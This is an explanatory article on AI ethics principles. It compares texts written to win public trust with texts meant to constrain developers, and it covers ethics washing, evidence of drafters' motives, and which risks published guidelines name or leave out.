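# AI principles written to win public acceptance rather than to constrain developers

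## What separates principles that reassure the public from principles that limit developers?

AI principles are published lists of general norms for building or using artificial intelligence, usually without legal force. Governments, companies, professional bodies, charities and international organisations issue them. A typical list is short and broad. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has five principles: AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent and explainable, be robust, secure and safe, and have people who are accountable for it. Many issuers say they write these lists to promote public trust. Other people want the lists to limit what companies may build and sell. The two aims may lead drafters to make different choices about which risks to name, tone down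 or leave out.

A court can punish someone who breaks a law, while someone who breaks a principle usually faces no more than embarrassment. The OECD makes this distinction in its own procedures. Its Council can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that does not abstain, or Recommendations, which are not legally binding but commit governments to do their best to follow them. For AI, the governments chose the weaker instrument, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Technical standards are often voluntary too, but engineers write them in enough detail to test a product against them. An employer can discipline staff who ignore company policy, but it can also rewrite that policy. *Soft law 2.0*, a paper by researchers at Arizona State University, classes Google's published AI principles as norms for Google's own employees that also give outsiders an idea of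 what to expect.

### The first wave and what followed

Talks between governments on AI ethics intensified after Japan put the subject on the G7 agenda in 2016. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant counted 634 AI programmes of "soft law", or texts that set expectations no government can directly enforce, published between 2001 and 2019. These included strategies, standards and codes of conduct, as well as 158 sets of principles in the narrow sense. About 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 to 2019. Public bodies alone wrote more than a third, so the common view that principles come from industry is at best half right. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt cited a separate count of at least 84 initiatives in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). In May 2019, the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted the first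 intergovernmental AI principles, as AIhub reported in *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*.

These texts are still in use. OECD governments revised theirs in 2023 and 2024, adding among other things that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. India issued the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. The first of its seven principles is "Trust is the Foundation" and the third is "Innovation over Restraint". The developers of the most capable models now publish longer documents, called frontier safety frameworks, that describe how they plan to manage risk as their systems improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. It also finds that most risk management remains voluntary, although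 a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

### One norm written two ways

A text has a *trust-building purpose* if the people behind it wanted to make the public, customers or voters more willing to accept AI. It has a *constraining purpose* if they wanted to stop or limit particular conduct by those who develop or deploy AI. Trust-building succeeds when attitudes change, but constraint succeeds only when a company drops or alters something it would otherwise have done.

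The difference is easiest to see in a single norm, such as fairness. "Systems should be fair" states it as a value, but a rule that limits developers needs five parts, which a hypothetical rule on hiring software can illustrate.

| Part | The norm as a limit |
|---|---|
| Addressee | Any company that sells software for ranking job applicants |
| Forbidden act | Selling a version that rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men |
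| Threshold | A gap of more than five percentage points |
| Check | An outside laboratory tests each version before release |
| Consequence | The regulator blocks a version that fails, and fines a company that sells it anyway |

*A Grammar of Institutions*, by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, similarly breaks statements into an actor, a word such as "must" or "may", an action, the conditions, and an "or else". A statement with all five components is a rule, and one that lacks only the "or else" is a norm. "Systems should be fair" is not even a norm, because software cannot take on an obligation and the statement names no other actor. Crawford and Ostrom do not list the check as a separate component, but it deserves its own line for AI because developers often hold the only evidence of a breach, and fines do not deter breaches that the regulator never learns about.

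Real texts fall between these extremes. The OECD governments wrote that "AI actors", the organisations and people who build or run systems, should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable. This specifies who should act and what they should do. But the governments set no threshold beyond the phrase "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art", and they provided no inspector or penalty. Such gaps are common. Of the 634 programmes that Gutierrez and Marchant counted, only about 30% publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation, and just 12 are voluntary moratoria or bans.

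Drafters may leave gaps because they disagree, not merely because they want to reassure. Writing a limit forces people to settle arguments that stating a value lets them postpone. The invented rule above defines fairness as equal treatment of equally qualified people, so somebody who thinks fairness requires employers to hire more women overall would reject it. Mittelstadt calls words like "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and rationally interpret them differently, and the conflict surfaces only when someone tries to apply them. Forty-two governments could all sign up to fairness, but they might never have agreed on a limit of five percentage points.

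Limits also have drawbacks. A company that meets a threshold has little reason to do better, and it may neglect whatever the test does not measure. The philosopher Onora O'Neill described this effect in British public services in her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. Schools had reason to choose the easier exam board, and hospitals had reason to favour the procedures that shortened waiting lists fastest. A good limit therefore needs a measure that tracks the harm, and such a measure is hard to find for many AI risks.

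### Trust and trustworthiness

O'Neill is better known for objecting to the goal of "rebuilding trust". In a talk at the Houses of Parliament, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill argued that the sensible aim is to trust those who deserve it and refuse those who do not, rather than to increase trust. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him too much. Placing trust well requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. One may trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

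Trustworthiness is a property of the company or system, while trust is an attitude people have towards it. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) stress that neither guarantees the other. Users may avoid a sound system, or rely on a bad one because they overestimate what it can do. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers on responsible AI that discuss trust and found that researchers often use the two words interchangeably, and often assume that following ethical principles will produce trust without showing that it does.

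A published list of principles can raise trust in a company without making it more trustworthy. Most people cannot inspect an AI system or the company behind it, but they can see that the company has announced principles, and they may reasonably infer that somebody inside checks products against them. Duenser and Douglas describe something close to this as procedural trust, in which a party signals reliability by announcing that it follows a set of procedures. If the company does not follow such procedures, the inference is wrong. A company can also become more trustworthy without gaining trust, as when a regulator forces it to test its products properly and the public never hears of it. Visible controls can even lower trust, because people may credit the controls rather than the company for good behaviour.

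Opinion surveys cannot settle which of these has happened, because they record only attitudes. O'Neill observes in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* that such data are most useful to those who want to influence the people surveyed, such as political parties and advertisers. For someone deciding whether to rely on a company, a better sign is what the company stands to lose. O'Neill's example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to the customer, which is good evidence that it means what it says. By this test, the last two parts of a binding norm, the check and the consequence, would give the public a sound reason for trust as well as restrain the developer.

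### Trust as a declared aim

Governments have been open about wanting the public to trust AI. In April 2019 the European Commission published *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, which endorsed the seven requirements in its expert group's ethics guidelines. The Commission called ethical AI a "win-win proposition". It wrote that respect for fundamental rights was essential in itself, but would also help the public accept AI and give European companies an advantage by establishing "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI". The guidelines created no new legal obligations.

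Australia's government took a similar approach the same year, when Karen Andrews, then Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, opened a consultation with the press release *Seeking feedback on ethics of artificial intelligence*. The release starts from the premise that Australia needs trust in AI to realise its benefits. Andrews asked for people's concerns about privacy, transparency, data security, accountability and equity. The resulting principles were to be a guide that organisations "can use" so that their AI would meet community expectations, within a wider programme for economic growth and 1.25 million new jobs. The release does not propose to forbid anything. The OECD committee that commissioned the 2019 principles asked its experts for principles "to foster trust in and adoption of AI".

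A declared aim of this kind is weak evidence of how the drafters acted on it. Ministers present most policies as good for growth, including strict ones, and the Commission's document also has a constraining side. The Commission warned that careless use of AI would lead to "problematic outcomes" and make people reluctant to use it, and wrote that AI should be worthy of the public's trust. It also held that the less control a human has over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance that system needs. This last principle points towards a limit, although it comes with no number or penalty.

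### Ethics washing, and sincere principles that fail

The harshest reading of such documents is that they are *ethics washing*, the use of ethical language to gain credit or delay regulation without changing conduct. The technology-policy scholar Ben Wagner helped spread the term in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018), crediting it to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge that May. Wagner complained that companies and governments had come to treat ethics as the easy alternative to regulation. As one example, he described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethical the company was, while blaming the British government for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people was shared without a legal basis.

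Wagner did not want to abandon ethics. He proposed six minimum criteria for telling serious frameworks from thin ones:

- early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake
- independent outside oversight
- openness about how decisions are made
- a stable, justified list of standards
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights
- a clear statement of what happens when the commitments conflict with the law

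Wagner's criteria and the five parts of a binding norm both require an outside check. But none of Wagner's criteria requires a penalty, so a company could ignore a framework that meets them all and face no consequence beyond bad publicity.

The accusation of ethics washing has since become common. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group behind the EU guidelines, made it against the process that produced them. Edward Harcourt, in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, describes the practice as soothing a worry about AI with "a meaningless kitemark", a reference to the British mark of product quality. The charge is also easy to overuse, and Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, named the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics altogether. Wanting to build trust is not in itself ethics washing, and the charge needs evidence that the issuer took the credit and carried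 on as before.

Sincerely written principles can fail too, for reasons Mittelstadt draws from a comparison with medicine. AI principles resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which seem to work tolerably well, but medicine has several things that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of keeping patients healthy and owe them a duty of loyalty, while a developer's company owes its main duty to shareholders. Medicine has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, often after disasters, as when the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. Ethics committees and professional boards turn medicine's broad principles into decisions about actual cases. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise, whereas a software engineer in most countries doesn't need a licence.

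Medicine has commercial pressures too, since hospitals must balance their books and private firms develop many drugs. Mittelstadt answers this objection by arguing that strict regulation stops those pressures from overriding the patient's interests. This is persuasive, but it implies that much of the credit for medicine's record belongs to the law around its principles rather than to the principles themselves. On professional codes, he cites a meta-analysis in which simply having a code made no measurable difference to how often people behaved unethically; codes helped only where an organisation built them into its culture and enforced them. Signing a vague code requires nothing of a developer but immediately improves its reputation. Even principles written in good faith therefore risk giving "false assurances" if no duties and sanctions back them.

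Mittelstadt allows that the approach through principles could count as a success if AI ethics produced a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users. A vague text may be a step towards a strict one, and the same officials may want public confidence now and enforceable limits later. Wagner also later co-wrote *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (2021) with Sylvie Delacroix. Most principles probably both reassure the public and limit developers to some degree, and much of their content suits both purposes. A government that wants people to accept AI has good reason to promise them privacy, and sometimes to enforce that promise.

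Principles that reassure the public differ from principles that limit developers in how they treat risks that are alarming to mention and expensive to control. Someone writing to win public acceptance has a motive to describe such a risk mildly or leave it out, while someone writing to constrain developers has a motive to put it first. But a committee that needs every member's consent might drop the same risk because one member objected, so readers often can't tell from the finished text alone why it was left out.

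## How can a reader tell which purpose a document was written for?

A finished set of principles rarely includes the arguments behind it. To find out why a risk is missing, a reader has to look at who asked for the document, who wrote it, what earlier drafts contained and what the issuer did afterwards. This evidence seldom proves a motive, but it can make some explanations much less likely than others.

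### Six motives

People publish AI principles for more reasons than to reassure the public or constrain developers. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) sorts the reasons for publishing into six motives, two each for the issuer's goals, its strategies for reaching them, and the signals it wants to send. The examples below come from that paper and from a later chapter, *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022), which draws on a collection of 112 texts.

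| Pair | Motive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Social responsibility: to benefit society and reduce harm | The engineers' association IEEE wrote 294 pages on putting human well-being first |
| Goals | Competitive advantage: to get ahead of others economically or politically | Malta's government sought an edge in the global economy |
| Strategies | Strategic planning: to guide change inside the organisation | Qatar's planners set out how to build up national AI research |
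| Strategies | Strategic intervention: to change the world outside, including the law | Microsoft argued that AI had to mature before governments could write rules for it |
| Signals | Signalling social responsibility: to look responsible, whether or not one is | Critics accused Google of this over an ethics board that allegedly had no real veto |
| Signals | Signalling leadership: to look like a leader in AI | Mexico's strategy celebrated joining an "elite club" of countries with AI plans |

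The Google example has the weakest support. In 2020 Schiff and colleagues declined to attribute that motive to any particular organisation, and their later chapter only reports that others had made the accusation.

A trust-building purpose most closely matches the motive of signalling social responsibility, but only roughly. A company may advertise its safety work because people have misjudged it, or because it hopes competitors will follow. A constraining purpose fits two of the motives, since a company can write principles to bind its own laboratories and a charity can write them to get a law passed. The second of these motives, strategic intervention, also covers a company that promises to regulate itself so that the government won't.

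Readers therefore can't use the typology to determine which purpose a given document was written for. It is more useful as a warning against sorting issuers into the sincere and the disingenuous. Schiff and colleagues note that stated motives can differ from real ones, that divisions of one company may want different things, and that drafters may not be clear about their own reasons. In the 2020 paper, they admitted they lacked "a systematic method for inferring motivations".

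### What each kind of evidence can prove

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for evidence that political scientists can use when reconstructing decisions from documents. A burglary can illustrate them. In a hoop test, the culprit must have been in town that night, so an alibi elsewhere clears a suspect, but being in town doesn't prove guilt. A signed confession is a smoking gun, which proves guilt but whose absence doesn't clear anyone. Clear video of the burglar's face is doubly decisive because it identifies one person and rules out the rest. The suspect's debts are a straw in the wind, which shifts the odds slightly. Collier adds that these categories are not rigid, and that the same fact may count for more or less depending on what an investigator already knows.

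Most evidence about AI principles is a straw in the wind. The kinds below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

Issuers usually write the foreword for the public, so it mainly shows how they want readers to see the text. The mandate is better evidence because it comes before the drafting. The OECD committee asked for principles that would foster trust and adoption, which proves that it wanted acceptance, but not that its experts left anything out to get it. Mandates are stronger evidence of what drafters had no authority to do. The European Commission asked its expert group only for non-binding guidelines, as the group's coordinator explains in Smuha (2019), *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, so the lack of penalties in those guidelines doesn't show what the experts themselves wanted.

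Another clue is the usual work of the body that commissioned the document. Among the texts that Schiff and colleagues collected, Finland's report on AI and work came from the ministry for economic affairs and employment, and Malta's strategy came from a secretariat for financial services, the digital economy and innovation. Officials in such departments are accountable for growth and jobs, whereas a data protection authority is accountable for breaches. But economic ministries also write strict rules, such as those on product safety.

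Membership lists show who was in a position to press for a change or block one. According to the OECD's list, a South Korean vice-minister, Wonki Min, chaired both its expert group and the committee that set the group up, so the experts were not fully independent of the committee. Membership lists don't show how people argued. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, relays complaints that industry-friendly voices dominated the EU group and that it had too few ethicists. Smuha replies that on the most controversial points, opinions often did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. Smuha coordinated the group, and so saw the arguments first-hand but also had a reason to defend the process.

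Successive drafts are stronger evidence. If a risk appears in one draft and not in the next, somebody removed it, so the committee can't have overlooked it. To learn who removed it and why, a reader needs minutes or participants' accounts, and these can conflict. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that industry representatives had got fixed prohibitions deleted from the EU guidelines, while Smuha stressed that the consensus rule stopped any one group from imposing its views. Signatures can mislead too. No member of the EU group used the right to publish a dissent, yet in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* one member called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud". Conclusive evidence would be minutes showing that a drafter accepted that a risk was real and asked to cut it because it would frighten people.

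Consultation responses show what the drafters knew others wanted. If the drafters accepted most requests for gentler wording, refused most requests for limits, and gave no reasons on the merits, that suggests the document was written to build trust. A raw count of comments is less informative, because well-staffed organisations can send more of them and some requests deserve refusal. The EU group received over 500 comments, including complaints that its draft was too negative about AI and complaints that it was too optimistic, so it could not have satisfied everyone. It also published a summary of how it handled the main points. Few other groups leave such a record because, as Stix observes, most ask for feedback before drafting begins, if at all.

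Giving inspectors money and powers takes more commitment than publishing principles. Schiff and colleagues reason that an organisation willing to undergo costly scrutiny, especially by outsiders, is less likely to be engaged in pure signalling. Generous funding for inspectors is therefore good evidence that a document was meant to constrain developers. Thin funding is weaker evidence of the opposite. Critics thought the recommendations of a New York City task force on the city's automated decision systems were weak and, Stix reports, partly blamed the resources the city had given it to survey the field. The city may never have wanted strong recommendations, or it may have underestimated the work.

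The best evidence of whether a text limits anybody is how people use it afterwards. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, treats ethics washing as a failure to put principles into regular practice, rather than as the writing of principles. The EU guidelines do well on this measure, because the Commission built its first proposal for legal duties on high-risk systems around their seven requirements. Later use is a poorer guide to what the drafters intended, because new political leaders can turn a reassuring text into law or abandon one that was meant to impose limits.

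### Symbolic and substantive ethics work

In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) define ethics washing by behaviour alone, because outsiders trying to detect it cannot observe intentions. An organisation is ethics washing if it signals a commitment to ethics and then fails to act in ways that sufficiently match the signal. Under this definition, a company that behaves badly but never advertises its ethics is not ethics washing.

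Their tests concern ethics offices, the units within a company that work to align its products with its stated values. They argue that such an office is merely symbolic unless it has power, meaning that it can get other units to do what they otherwise would not. Drawing on a theory of organisations from 1971, they set three conditions for power:

- the office handles uncertainties that matter to the organisation, such as how regulators will react to a product
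- the organisation could not easily find a substitute for it
- its work is central, so that closing it would quickly disrupt the organisation's main business

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council fails these tests. Google announced the council in March 2019 to advise on its AI principles and dissolved it nine days later, after criticism of its membership. Its members were unpaid and would have met four times a year to give advice that research teams could ignore. Biddle and colleagues argue that even if the council had survived, closing it would have disrupted nothing important.

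To apply the framework, an investigator can first check whether the office is genuine by asking whether it issues specific requirements and justifies them by the company's stated values. The investigator can then assess the office's power by asking whether projects need its approval, whether it can refuse, and whether it ever has. Questions about monitoring cover the office's budget, its staff numbers relative to the research teams, and whether former employees may criticise the company freely. Monitoring matters because even an office with power may be too small for the company, waive reviews when a deadline is close, or help managers cover up misconduct.

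Biddle and colleagues also argue that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer such questions in good faith. If it refuses, they see reason to suspect ethics washing, though better evidence could overturn the suspicion. One objection is that this standard is too demanding, since even an office that only puts up posters might make a researcher think twice. They accept this point and say that a powerless office is a common means of ethics washing, but not proof of it.

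The framework is "not a research instrument or protocol", and it tests offices rather than documents, but one of its questions also works well for documents. It asks whether anyone has ever stopped or changed a project by citing the principles. Schiff and colleagues suggest five features of a document that may predict success: engagement with particular laws, specificity, reach, monitoring and enforcement, and plans for follow-up. A British parliamentary committee was specific when it recommended that a named public body study Open Banking as a model for sharing personal data securely. Intel's recommendation that "robust" privacy frameworks should also apply to AI is vaguer, because it gives nobody in particular anything to do. The five features are hypotheses, and reach is a doubtful sign of seriousness, because a text written only to reassure also needs a wide readership.

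### Rival explanations for a missing risk

If the drafts show that a committee dropped a risk from the final document, it may have wanted to reassure the public, but the cause could also be its voting rules, its deadline, disagreement among experts, existing law or a narrow remit.

Under a consensus rule, one determined member can remove a sentence that everybody else supports. The rule should remove disputed promises as readily as disputed warnings, so if a committee cuts every contested warning but keeps contested claims about AI's benefits, consensus can't be the whole explanation. The EU group worked by consensus and would have voted only if that failed, and its record gives some support to consensus as an explanation for what was cut. Members fought over a principle of beneficence, the duty to do good, as well as over long-term dangers, and the four principles they published don't include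 beneficence.

A short deadline leaves sections missing or half-finished. The EU group had nine months to finish its guidelines, with 52 members and a second report due a few months later. Smuha notes that another Commission group had the same nine months but only nine members. Haste is a poor explanation for deleting a warning that drafters had already written. The next edition is a good check, because drafters who ran out of time should restore the warning once they have more, while those who found it unwelcome will probably leave it out again.

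Experts may sincerely doubt that a risk exists. The EU group argued about artificial general intelligence (machines able to learn any intellectual task that a human can) until the last hour of its last meeting, and the public comments split in the same way. A reader can look for evidence in the reasons people gave. A sceptic objects that a warning is false or speculative, whereas someone protecting public confidence objects that it will cause alarm. People may say "too speculative" when they mean "too alarming", because it sounds more respectable. A reader can test for this by checking whether the same experts accepted equally speculative claims about benefits.

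Drafters may also leave a risk out because the law already deals with it. A reader can check whether a statute covers the harm and whether anyone enforces it. But existing law doesn't explain the omission if the drafters repeated other legal duties. The EU experts, for example, listed privacy among their requirements even though European data protection law already covered it and they treated obeying the law as a separate component of trustworthy AI.

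Finland's working group on AI and work wrote that protecting the most vulnerable people was a job for social policy, then explained that proposals on social policy were outside its mandate. If a mandate was set before drafting began and excludes a subject, the drafters probably weren't avoiding that subject. But whoever wrote the mandate may have made it narrow to keep the subject out.

These explanations can be true together, as Collier acknowledges about rival hypotheses in a 2019 addendum. For instance, a consensus rule gives every member a veto, and the member who uses it may be worried about public acceptance. A reader who finds such a rule should still check what the objector said.

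### Scoring a sentence through its drafts

A reader needs to describe a change consistently before explaining it. A simple scale, made up for illustration, scores a risk 0 if the text leaves it out, 1 if the text only mentions it, 2 if it sets a duty with exceptions or weak wording, and 3 if it prohibits the practice. The example below applies the scale to an invented sentence about software that guesses workers' feelings from their faces or voices.

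| Version | Invented sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Employers must not use AI to infer workers' emotions. | 3 |
| Second draft | Employers should avoid using AI to infer workers' emotions unless they have a legitimate business need. | 2 |
| Final text | AI that infers workers' emotions may raise questions about privacy. | 1 |

The risk drops two points but appears in every version, so it is softened rather than omitted. Schiff and colleagues coded about 25 ethics topics by recording only whether each was present. A researcher using that method would score all three versions the same.

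The scores are only a ranking, so a fall from 3 to 2 may not matter as much as a fall from 1 to 0. They also don't account for enforcement. An unenforced ban scores 3, while a qualified duty backed by inspections and fines scores 2, even though it may restrain companies far more. Two people should score each draft separately, before they learn who asked for which change, because distinguishing a mention from a weak duty is partly a matter of judgement.

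A reader can learn more from the scores by comparing several risks across the same drafts. A short deadline or a consensus rule should lower the scores for any contested or difficult passage. If the purpose was to build trust, the scores should fall most for risks that would alarm the public, even where the experts agreed about the danger and had time to write it down.

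## Which risks do AI principles name, and which do they leave out?

Several research teams have counted the topics in large sets of AI principles. Most of the counts stop in 2019, before the release of ChatGPT, so they cover only the early texts. Drafters usually wrote about transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. They seldom wrote about AI's environmental cost, the power it might give to a few companies, or whether some systems should exist at all.

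### The common core

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviews 84 sets of principles or guidelines, found by searching online collections and Google until April 2019. Private companies had written 19 of them and government agencies 18. No African or South American country had issued one on its own. Two reviewers coded the texts separately, drew their categories from the texts' wording, and grouped related words under eleven principles. For example, they counted "bias", "equality" and "redress" under justice and fairness.

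In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) chose 22 prominent guidelines and applied a stricter rule. He counted a topic only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph, except in documents so short that they mention topics only briefly.

| Topic | Texts out of 84 (Jobin's team) | Texts out of 22 (Hagendorff) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 16 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 18 |
| Avoiding harm, safety | 60 | 16 |
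| Responsibility, accountability | 60 | 17 |
| Privacy | 47 | 18 |
| Trust | 28 | no separate count |
| Future of work | no separate count | 9 |
| Military use, dual use, arms race | no separate count | 8 |
| Environment | 14 | 2 (hidden costs only) |

The rows match only roughly. Hagendorff grouped the goal of sustainability with well-being and the common good, and counted the hidden costs of AI, such as energy and low-paid labour, separately.

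Other teams found a similar core. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues identified eight recurring principles in 36 documents. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) examined 112 documents from 25 countries, and the five leading topics were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability. The teams read many of the same texts, which weakens the confirmation. Both samples in the table include the principles of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Schiff's team checked its collection against Jobin's.

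Jobin and colleagues found no principle that appeared in all 84 texts they reviewed. Drafters also meant different things by the same words. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits as a way to achieve transparency, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Companies also wrote much more about fairness and unwanted bias than about discrimination, the word that laws use.

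A third of the documents include trust as a value. Several issuers, especially companies, wanted to build public trust through education and awareness campaigns. A smaller number objected that trust may weaken scrutiny of the companies that make AI. But drafters referred to preventing harm about one and a half times as often as to doing good, which would be surprising if they were simply advertising AI. They were mostly concerned with discrimination, breaches of privacy and bodily injury.

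### The rarer risks

The most revealing omission is AI's environmental harm. Hagendorff noticed that drafters repeatedly praised AI for helping to build a sustainable society, yet almost none of them mentioned the lithium mining, electricity and electronic waste behind it. The exceptions came from AI Now, an American research institute. Drafters who recommended AI for its environmental benefits were already thinking about the environment, so they can't simply have overlooked the subject. One would expect somebody trying to win acceptance to mention the benefits and leave out the harm. Ignorance may explain part of the omission, since the energy use of large models attracted much less attention then than now.

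Job losses show the opposite pattern. Governments, which often want the public to accept AI for the sake of growth, raised unemployment more than companies or campaigners did, but tended to play it down. Schiff and colleagues found that public bodies often responded to the prospect of displaced workers by endorsing "creative destruction", with more education and retraining to help people adapt. They gave less attention to larger changes such as rebuilding the social safety net. A simple count of topics would miss this softening and record unemployment as a risk that governments take seriously.

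Only 8 of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed dealt with military or dual use, and hardly any covered political abuse through propaganda, deepfakes or election fraud. None addressed who pays for AI research, although companies fund much of the work done at universities.

The loss of human control over very capable AI is harder to assess, partly because Hagendorff changed his mind about it. In the preprint of the same paper, he called the absence of existential threats the "most striking aspect" of the guidelines (Hagendorff, 2019). In the published version, he listed it among the omissions "that can be justified", because he considered artificial general intelligence "purely speculative". His sample of guidelines had hardly changed between the two versions, growing only from 21 texts to 22.

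His claim that no guideline discusses the subject is also too strong. The sample includes OpenAI's charter, which is about developing artificial general intelligence safely. Schiff and colleagues reported more cautiously that existential threats were among the six topics that received the least attention, and that the drafters who raised them mostly called them uncertain or unrealistic. Experts are less dismissive now. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes a survey of 272 AI experts in 37 countries, who gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes if current trends continue.

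The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a comparison in which companies mentioned artificial general intelligence much more than other institutions did, and privacy and security much less. A company that hopes to build one has reasons to discuss the technology, since even a warning about its power advertises the company's ambition.

### Company, government and NGO texts

Schiff and colleagues made the most careful comparison by type of author. They started with 224 documents published between January 2016 and July 2019, and kept the 112 that dealt with both AI and ethics and were available in English. Two people read each document and scored it on 25 topics. A topic scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if it got a passing mention, and 2 if it had its own section or principle or was developed in some other way. The team spent more than 40 hours reconciling the scores.

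| | Public bodies | NGOs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average number of topics, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score per topic, from 0 to 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Share that go beyond a passing mention of law | more than half | about a third | about a fifth |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

On average, company documents cover 3.5 fewer topics than NGO documents and 4.6 fewer than those of public bodies. NGOs here include universities and professional associations as well as campaign groups. Company documents also score lower overall because they omit more topics. When the team excluded absent topics, the average scores were similar in all three groups, at roughly 1.5 to 1.6, so companies develop the topics they do address about as fully as governments and NGOs do.

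Length is an alternative explanation, because a 14-page document has less room for 25 topics than a 46-page one. Schiff and colleagues accept that it could account for some of their findings. Hagendorff's figures suggest that length matters less among companies. IBM's guide covers six topics in 4,488 words, while Google covers the same number in 882 words and Microsoft in 75. The comparison favors Microsoft, because a brief mention counts as much as a longer discussion, but IBM evidently had room for more topics.

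In Hagendorff's table, industry texts cover an average of 9.1 topics and scientific texts 10.8, a small gap. But he classed two very long documents from IEEE, the engineers' association, as industry, while Schiff and colleagues count professional associations as NGOs. Without those two documents, Hagendorff's industry average falls to 6.8.

Companies also drafted their documents more privately. About three quarters of company documents came from a single organisation or a small closed group, while about three quarters of public-sector documents came from processes at least partly open to outsiders. Documents from closed processes covered fewer topics, but this doesn't prove that wider participation adds topics, because companies differ from governments in many other ways. Schiff's team relied on each document's own account of its drafting, so it may have missed some consultations.

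Companies ranked social responsibility and trust higher than governments and NGOs did, while NGOs wrote more than companies about accountability, misinformation and hostile uses of AI. Schiff and colleagues think that companies' emphasis on responsibility, combined with narrow coverage and little discussion of law, may reflect a wish to look responsible that partly replaces real concern. They also offer a more innocent explanation, that companies feel responsible for their products and customers and leave wider social problems to governments. This explanation works well for unemployment but less well for accountability and hostile use, which are largely about what companies' own products do once they are on sale.

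Company guidelines continued to show this pattern after the first wave. Suzuki (2023) collected guidelines from 49 technology companies between December 2022 and April 2023 for *Evaluation of Document Similarity between Corporate AI Ethics Guideline and UNESCO's AI Ethics Recommendation*. He used a language model to measure how closely they resembled ten aspects of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. The guidelines matched it well on privacy and data protection, but tended to give low priority to sustainability, including the environment and effects on local cultures.

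### Whether to build a system at all

Counting the topics in AI principles cannot detect an assumption that all the drafters share. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) looked for such assumptions in seven prominent statements issued up to May 2018. These were the Montréal and Toronto declarations and statements from the industry-backed Partnership on AI, OpenAI, the police-equipment company Axon, a group of former technology insiders, and a community of researchers on algorithmic fairness. They used frame analysis, a method of studying which problems and solutions a text emphasizes and which it leaves out.

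Greene and colleagues argue that the drafters treated AI as inevitable. The Partnership on AI, for example, wrote that AI would "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market. If AI is certain to arrive, the only ethical question left is how to design it. The drafters therefore scrutinised engineers' choices more closely than business decisions, such as which products to sell and to whom, and their remedy for every problem was a better-built system. Greene and colleagues conclude that none of the seven statements offers "not building" as a real alternative.

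When Axon set up an ethics board to oversee AI for policing, its chief executive told the *Washington Post* that it would be "both naive and counterproductive" to say the police shouldn't have the new technologies. The board could discuss how to build a product, but he made clear that it could not veto the company's plans.

The Montréal drafters came closer to questioning business itself by asking about the concentration of power and wealth in a few AI companies. But the principle they derived from it was about developing AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination. A reader counting topics could credit them with covering corporate power, though they proposed nothing to reduce it.

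Seven statements, chosen for their prominence, cannot show how common this way of thinking was. There were also exceptions. The Partnership on AI promised to oppose uses that would violate international conventions or human rights. Google's principles, published just after the sample closed, listed applications the company would not pursue. Hagendorff credits the Montréal Declaration with forbidding the use of AI to impose a particular way of life on people. But the main point holds in a much larger collection, where Gutierrez and Marchant found that only about 2% of soft-law programmes were voluntary moratoria or bans.

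### Counts from 2025 and 2026

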